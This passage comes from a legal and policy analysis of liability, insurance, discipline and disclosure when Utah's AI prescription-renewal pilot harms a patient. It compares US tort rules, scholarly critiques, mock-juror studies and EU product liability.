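At this stage, the learned intermediary argument is much weaker because no physician acted as an intermediary between the software and the patient. The company might blame the pharmacist instead. If the pharmacy's own system showed both drugs, that could reduce the company's share of the damages, but probably not to zero.

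### Nobody ever reviewed it

In the last stage, a physician audits 10% of renewals each month. If a renewal outside that sample harms a patient, the prescription still has a physician's name on it, even though she did nothing for that patient. It is uncertain whether a name alone creates a duty of care.

Even if it does, the family would struggle to prove causation, because they normally have to show that better care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If the company had doubled its audit to 20%, there would still have been an 80% chance that nobody read this renewal, and a monthly audit would probably have come too late anyway.

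The family's claim is much stronger if the same fault had affected earlier patients. A 10% audit would probably have included at least one of 20 earlier cases. If an auditor saw one and the company did nothing, the family could argue that the company had been warned. A physician of record who knew about the fault and let the tool continue would also be at risk of liability.

Otherwise, the main claim is against the company for its software. American courts have traditionally been unsure whether software is a "product", but they have allowed some relevant claims. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a surgeon in Virginia ordered continuous oxygen monitoring, and the hospital's ordering software scheduled it for the next morning. The patient suffered brain damage in the meantime. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could decide whether the software's design was to blame. In 2025 a federal judge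 in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app. In the first case a surgeon still placed the order, and the second did not involve medical care, so neither settles how the law treats a tool that prescribes.

All this assumes that spironolactone was on the list. If the records network had lost it and the patient forgot to mention it, a reviewing physician would have had a better defence. The patient would then claim that the company designed a tool to renew blood-pressure drugs without a complete record or a recent blood test. The company would respond that she gave it wrong information. Under Utah law, her share of fault would reduce the award, and she would get nothing if that share reached 50%. A jury may be reluctant to blame her much for forgetting, since a tool that depends on patients' memories should allow for lapses.

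### What Utah's terms do

The agreements protect companies only from enforcement by the state's licensing authorities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote into Doctronic's contract that patients keep every legal remedy. The same is true of the newer pilots, whose agreements do not shield companies or their clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

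In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists three further protections:

- A licensed physician is the prescriber of record, and every prescription goes out under her licence and national identifier.
- The company may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in its user terms.
- Before it enrols a patient, the company must have insurance that explicitly covers harm started by AI, or insure itself.

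The company's insurance matters because in Utah each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a jury awards the family $1 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the doctor who started spironolactone, 30% to the physician who approved the renewal and 40% to the company. If the company is bankrupt and uninsured, the family can collect $600,000 from the two doctors' insurers. If nobody reviewed the renewal and the company's share is 70%, the family can collect only $300,000, from the first doctor's insurer.

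Self-insurance would not help in that situation, because a company that insures itself pays claims out of its own money. The FAQ sets no minimum amount for either option. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says applicants must now submit their insurance policy and customer agreement before the state signs, so officials can read the exclusions first.

Insurers will also find it hard to price coverage for these tools. If a tool caused one serious injury in every 100,000 renewals and each cost $500,000, premiums would need to bring in $5 per renewal to cover the claims, more than the $4 that Doctronic charges. Nobody can yet know whether the rate is that low. By the rule of three, showing that it is would take 300,000 renewals without a serious injury. An insurer may respond by capping what it will pay, which would again leave the family to bear the rest of the loss.

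Doctronic's position is less clear than the FAQ implies. Its signed agreement has no clause about insurance or disclaimers, although the company must have enough "financial resources" to run the tool responsibly. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. The policy is more useful to patients than a promise in a contract if its coverage limits are high enough.

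### Mello's criticisms

Michelle Mello, the Stanford scholar who warned about scope creep, critiqued the pilot in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026. She thought the idea deserved serious consideration because many patients struggle to see a physician and doctors renew prescriptions by email without pay. But Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she found gaps in accountability, including terms of service in which Doctronic disclaimed liability for harm its products caused. The table compares her main concerns with what the state has published since.

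| Concern in March 2026 | Later response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's terms disclaim liability | The FAQ bars broad disclaimers | Doctronic's signed agreement has no such clause, and narrower limits may still be allowed |
| No plan for independent evaluation | The state has begun a review and approved outside evaluators | No results yet |
| No plan to publish Doctronic's findings | A data sheet in May, and quarterly public reports expected | Press accounts of the data sheet give no number of cases |
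| Patients lose visits that also provide preventive care | The state proposed fixed visit dates for a few drugs | It is unclear whether these took effect |

The ban on broad disclaimers is the most direct response, but the word "broadly" leaves room for narrower ones. A company could perhaps cap damages or require private arbitration, where the family would have no jury and the result might stay secret. American courts have often refused to enforce waivers that patients sign before medical treatment. A company whose software sends prescriptions to pharmacies would be hard to believe if it argued that it supplies software rather than treatment.

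Mello's article also highlights the promise not to enforce unprofessional-conduct laws. No later term reverses it, and the newer agreements contain similar promises.

### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in an influential 2019 paper that when an automated system fails, the human operator can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the attention fell on the pilots, although the automation had handed them control suddenly and in confusing conditions.

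A later prosecution in Arizona partly fits her argument. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while driving itself. Investigators criticised the company's software and its weak supervision of its drivers, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She did bear some blame, because she had been looking at a phone instead of the road.

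Tom Lawton, a British intensive care doctor, and his colleagues applied the idea to medicine in 2024. They warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who bear the legal consequences of an AI system's recommendation without understanding how the system reached it or having much control over it. The physician of record in the third stage is an even clearer example than the safety driver, because the driver could have looked up, while the physician had no case to review.

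The best reply is that patients need someone who is answerable for harm. A named physician has a licence, an insurer and a professional duty to respond to complaints, while a start-up may have closed by the time the case reaches court. A second insured defendant can also double what the family recovers, as in the $1 million example. A physician whose name will be on every order has a reason to object beforehand, perhaps by refusing to take responsibility for flecainide orders.

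These benefits depend on the physician of record having some power, though. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that physicians approve each refill either directly or through the protocol they set for the software. Nurses already give flu vaccines under standing orders, and the physician who signs such an order is responsible for the order but not usually for a nurse's mistake with one patient. By the same reasoning, the physician of record can fairly be held responsible for the drug list, the escalation rules and her response to reported errors, but not for a single renewal that she was never meant to see.

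If the supervising clinician did not help write the protocol and cannot stop the tool, naming her as supervisor is little more than a formality. A fair arrangement would let her read the logs and pause the tool, and require the company to pay any claim over a case she did not review.

Even that would not fully protect the supervising physician. At 10,000 renewals a month, her name would be on 120,000 orders a year. If one in 10,000 did serious harm, she could face 12 claims a year. Insurers must report malpractice payments made on a physician's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before letting her practise. The company would have to settle in its own name to keep cases she never saw off her record.

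### What mock jurors think

Two American experiments tested how ordinary people judge physicians who follow or reject AI advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer reported the first in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine* in 2021. They gave each of 2,000 adults one of four short stories in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting advice to provide standard care, but showed no similar leniency when the physician rejected advice to provide unusual care.

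Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published the second study in *NEJM AI* in 2025. About 1,300 people read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed or cancer. Between 70% and 80% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had not, compared with between 50% and 65% when the AI had missed it too. Participants who were told how often the AI raised false alarms judged a radiologist who had disagreed with it less harshly.

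These results suggest that a jury might be somewhat more lenient with the physician who approved the refill because the software had made the same mistake. The jury would probably treat her much more harshly if the software had escalated the case and she had approved it anyway. This gives reviewers a personal reason to accept escalations and a weaker reason to question the software's approvals, although the dangerous errors are among those approvals.

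The participants read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and then argue with each other. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. More importantly, neither experiment included a physician who had not seen the case. Researchers could easily add one to find out whether jurors would hold her responsible because her name is on the label.

### What courts have not decided

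Mello told Marketplace that courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the same way as the doctor who signs, mostly because nobody has asked them. Several questions about the refill case are therefore open:

- Does a physician owe a duty to a patient when her only connection to the case is her name on the prescription?
- Is a prescribing tool a product, a medical service or both?
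- Should a court compare the tool with a reasonable physician or with other software?
- How much does it help a company that it followed the state's terms?
- Does it hurt the company if the tool needed federal permission that it never obtained?

Whether the tool counts as a product or a service could affect the size of the award. Utah caps damages for pain and suffering at $450,000 in malpractice claims against healthcare providers. If the company counts as a provider, the cap may protect it, so the family's lawyer might prefer to call the tool a product. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that generative AI is more like a practitioner than a device, though he thinks this use meets the FDA's definition of a device. A court could reasonably apply product liability rules to the software's design and malpractice rules to the care the company provides with it.

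Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises a New England Journal of Medicine article by Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen. The three ask whether the tool should have gone through FDA review before use, and whether AI prescribing conflicts with federal misbranding law, which requires a licensed practitioner. If AI prescribing does break that law, the family's lawyer could offer the violation as evidence of carelessness, but would still have to show that it caused the injury.

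According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), many states introduced bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but none had passed one that year by the time of publication. In JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, lawyers suggest that the pilot's malpractice coverage for AI decisions may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility.

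Within 30 days of the agreement's end, Doctronic also has to report any harm to users and any lawsuit arising from the pilot. If the state did not extend the pilot, that report is due in late November 2026 and may contain the first evidence of such a claim.

### Other ways to pay

The simplest remedy is for the developer to accept liability in advance. The maker of the 2018 retinal test does this by contract, so a clinic that uses the test properly should not have to pay for a wrong reading. The American Medical Association (AMA) has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures. The AMA's *AI state advocacy policy priorities* lists physician liability as one of three main AI issues for the states. Making developers liable benefits physicians, but it also makes sense for safety, because only the developer can fix the software.

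A retinal test has clear boundaries because it receives an image and returns a result. A refill tool relies on records and patients' answers, so its maker could accept liability and then argue that a missing record or a forgetful patient caused the harm. A promise to accept liability would be useful only if it covered errors arising from the information the tool relied on.

Under enterprise liability, the organisation that runs the programme pays for negligence by anyone within it. American veterans' hospitals already work similarly, because patients sue the federal government rather than the doctor it employs. In the refill case, the family would not have to work out whether the reviewer, the auditor or an engineer was at fault. They would still have to prove that somebody was negligent, which may be difficult if the software failed despite reasonable testing.

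The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would go further and license the AI service as a new type of healthcare provider. The company would need a bond and insurance equivalent to malpractice cover. This would give the family an obvious defendant, but it might leave no clinician with a personal reason to object to a dangerous drug list.

Under no-fault compensation, patients don't have to prove negligence. In New Zealand, a public scheme pays for injuries caused by medical treatment, and patients generally give up the right to sue for compensation. The family could receive help within months instead of years. But the scheme only covers treatment given or directed by a registered health professional, so an unreviewed renewal might qualify only because a physician's name was on it. A refill programme could fund its own scheme with a fee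 on each renewal. The fee should be higher for tools that injure more patients, because a flat fee would give the company less reason to make its tool safer.

The European Union has chosen stricter product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software, including AI and cloud software, as a product. The patient must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

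Several provisions would help the family in the lisinopril case. Once the family had presented a plausible claim, a court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its log. If the company refused, the court would presume that the software was defective. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, but the family had shown that a defect or causal link was likely, the court could presume it. The company would also remain liable for faulty updates under its control, and it could not use its terms of service to avoid liability.

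A physician's mistake would not reduce what the company owed the family either. In the $1 million example, the family could claim the whole amount from the company, which could then try to recover part of it from the doctors. In Utah, the family has to pursue each share separately and loses whatever a defendant cannot pay.

The directive does not cover claims against physicians or hospitals for careless treatment. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive also does not require every maker to carry insurance, so even under strict liability a family could win a judgment against a company that cannot pay. It would probably serve patients best to hold the developer strictly liable, require insurance at a stated minimum, and hold physicians liable for the cases and protocols they actually reviewed.

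### Discipline, and telling the family

A lawsuit is meant to compensate an injured patient, while professional discipline is meant to protect future patients. A licensing authority can act against a careless physician even if nobody has been harmed.

In Utah, the physician of record may be open to a lawsuit but safe from state discipline. Under its agreement with Doctronic, the Division of Professional Licensing will not act against a clinician who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The state has therefore agreed not to enforce some licensing standards against such clinicians, though the standards themselves may be "untouched", as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ. A physician who approves renewals beforehand probably does not qualify, because she is more than the named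 prescriber.

Read literally, the second condition means that a named physician may lose her protection if she takes a pharmacist's call about a doubtful renewal, but keeps it if she never answers. The state could fix this by protecting her from discipline over cases she never saw, unless she ignored a warning.

Neither a lawsuit nor discipline guarantees that the family will find out what happened. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report harm to the state, but not to tell the patient that a renewal was a mistake. Physicians have an ethical duty to disclose harmful errors, but a physician of record who never saw the case cannot explain it without the log. The programme should therefore give the physician the log and name one person to call the family, tell them what is known and explain the rest when the investigation ends.

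Companies may fear that candour will bring more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits had fallen from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but there was no sign that admitting errors had led to more lawsuits.

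An investigation also has to look beyond the person who made the last mistake. If the company dismisses the physician who approved the renewal but adds no hard stop for the two drugs, her replacement will face the same bad recommendation.
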